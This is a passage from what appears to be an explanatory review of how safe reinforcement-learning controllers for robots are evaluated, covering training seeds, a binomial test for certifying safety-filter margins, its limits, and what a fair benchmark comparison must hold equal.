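More test episodes cannot make up for too few training runs. By the same calculation as for episodes, if all ten policies trained with a method turn out well, up to 26 per cent of future training runs could still produce a bad one. With five policies, the figure is 45 per cent.

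Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times to measure how the number of seeds affects scores. On average, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent above and below the mean score with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. A small study can also look precise by luck: on two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to score similarly.

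### Certifying a policy on fresh episodes

Kushwaha and Biron use a test that allows some failures and also helps to choose the filter's safety margin. They developed it because margins calibrated on one policy's data often failed on another's, as the previous section described. Suppose an operator accepts a 5 per cent risk of an unsafe episode and wants 95 per cent confidence. The procedure is as follows:

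1. Freeze the policy and list the margins to test, usually from largest to smallest, before collecting any test data.
2. Run 200 new episodes with the first margin and count the unsafe ones, k.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer unsafe episodes if the true risk were exactly 5 per cent.
4. If this probability is at most 5 per cent, the margin passes. Repeat the test for the next margin with 200 new episodes.
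5. Stop at the first margin that fails, and use the last one that passed.

The probability in the third step comes from the binomial distribution:

P(X ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(200, i) 0.05ⁱ 0.95²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ

where C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes from 200. With four unsafe episodes, the result is 2.6 per cent, so the margin passes. With five, it is 6.2 per cent and the margin fails. The observed failure rate must therefore be 2 per cent or less to support a claim that the true rate is at most 5 per cent.

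Testing several margins does not increase the chance of a wrong certificate. The procedure can return an unsafe margin only if the first unsafe margin on the list passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5 per cent. Each margin needs new episodes because changing the margin changes the robot's commands and therefore the states it visits. The test makes no assumption about the filter's model, since it counts observed outcomes.

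Kushwaha and Biron applied the procedure to 80 filtered policies, with 300 episodes per margin, and certified 68. In 200 further episodes for each certified policy, the worst failure rate was 4 per cent. On the quadrotor and cart-and-pole tasks, most certified policies needed no margin. On the running robots, testing only the original margin would have certified 6 of 20 policies, whereas testing several margins certified all 20. But larger margins made the robots move slowly, and for one group of five policies the average return fell from 2,546 to 318.

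The test also works for policies trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed without a filter, and 114 passed after Kushwaha and Biron added one and chose its margin.

Several limits follow from the design:

- The certificate covers one fixed policy and filter. If either changes, the engineer has to test again, so the method cannot certify a robot that is still learning.
- It covers only the violations the engineer chose to count. All five filtered policies for three-dimensional tracking received certificates for the altitude floor, although such policies broke other limits on 12.6 per cent of steps.
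- It applies only to the starting states and conditions of the test, which here came from a simulator.
- A policy can fail the test even if its risk is acceptable. With a true risk of 3 per cent and 300 episodes, it would pass only about 45 per cent of the time.

The order of the margins also matters. On the cart-and-pole tasks, the largest margin made the filter's constraints impossible to satisfy together, so every policy failed the first test. Kushwaha and Biron then chose a second list of smaller margins and ran new episodes. All 20 policies passed, but the second attempt raised the permitted chance of a wrong certificate from 5 to 10 per cent.

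A certificate for mixed conditions has the same weakness as a pooled result. Kushwaha and Biron drew each episode at random from normal flight and five disturbances, and certified 19 of 20 quadrotor policies. If the six conditions are equally likely, a policy could fail in 30 per cent of episodes under one condition and never under the others, and its overall risk would still be 5 per cent. An operator who expects to carry heavy loads should certify the drone for heavy loads separately.

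A 5 per cent risk is also far too high for most real flights. To show that the risk is below one failure in 1,000 flights, the same test needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure, which is easy in a simulator but expensive with a real drone.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Every controller should be tested under the same constraints, including any that the filter cannot enforce. Combining a filter with a learned multiplier is one way to do this. Researchers can then separately report violations of the constraints the filter does enforce, to show what it contributed.

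All controllers should also start from the same states, and tests of a safety guarantee should start in states from which safety is possible, which is an explicit condition of Oh and colleagues' theorem. Tests from unsafe states can measure recovery, but they need a separate score because a filter designed to prevent failures may have no way to recover from them.

Giving each method the same knowledge of the robot is harder. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, an MPC that improved its model from data reached its best performance with a tenth or less of the data the learners needed. They attribute this largely to the approximate model it started with. A fairer test could train the learners in a simulator built from the same approximate model, or count the data engineers used to obtain that model. The test should also include conditions the model leaves out. Yuan and colleagues found that one learner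 performed well under random disturbances to its commands but less well with a pole of the wrong length.

Sensing can change a result as much as the control method does. Safety Gym's simulated laser sensors each detect only one kind of object, so the robot never has to tell a goal from an obstacle. Tomilin and colleagues replaced such measurements with camera images on three tasks. Every method they tested earned less reward, and the cost limit became harder to meet. On the other five tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images. A filter that receives exact obstacle positions should therefore be compared with a planner or learner that also receives them.

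A fair comparison also requires a similar amount of tuning for each method. On one CRAX task, changing a single setting that limits the size of policy updates raised three methods' rewards from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of the previous leader. Kushwaha and Biron's LQR used the benchmark's default settings, so its low return is weak evidence of how a well-tuned controller would perform. The matched study of a learned and a geometric controller showed that tuning can account for much of a learned controller's apparent lead.

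Results also depend on the penalty weight. In Kushwaha and Biron's three-dimensional tracking task, a penalty one tenth as large raised the penalised learner's return from 192 to 205, and still no episode fell below the altitude floor. On the cart-and-pole tasks, a penalty ten times as large eliminated protected violations and brought the return within 1 point of the filtered learner's. No single weight worked well on every task. Kushwaha and Biron consider this a drawback of penalties, but acknowledge that their own method also needs constraints and margins chosen for each task.

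The training budget should include everything a method needs before its main training begins. On two-dimensional quadrotor tracking, the filtered learner had 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps, compared with 13.8 for the learner with a fixed penalty and 24.5 for the learner with a multiplier. But the filter's model came from another 20,000 steps, flown by an already trained policy with large random changes to its commands. On a real drone, any crashes during those flights, or while that first policy was learning to fly, would count toward the filtered learner's total.
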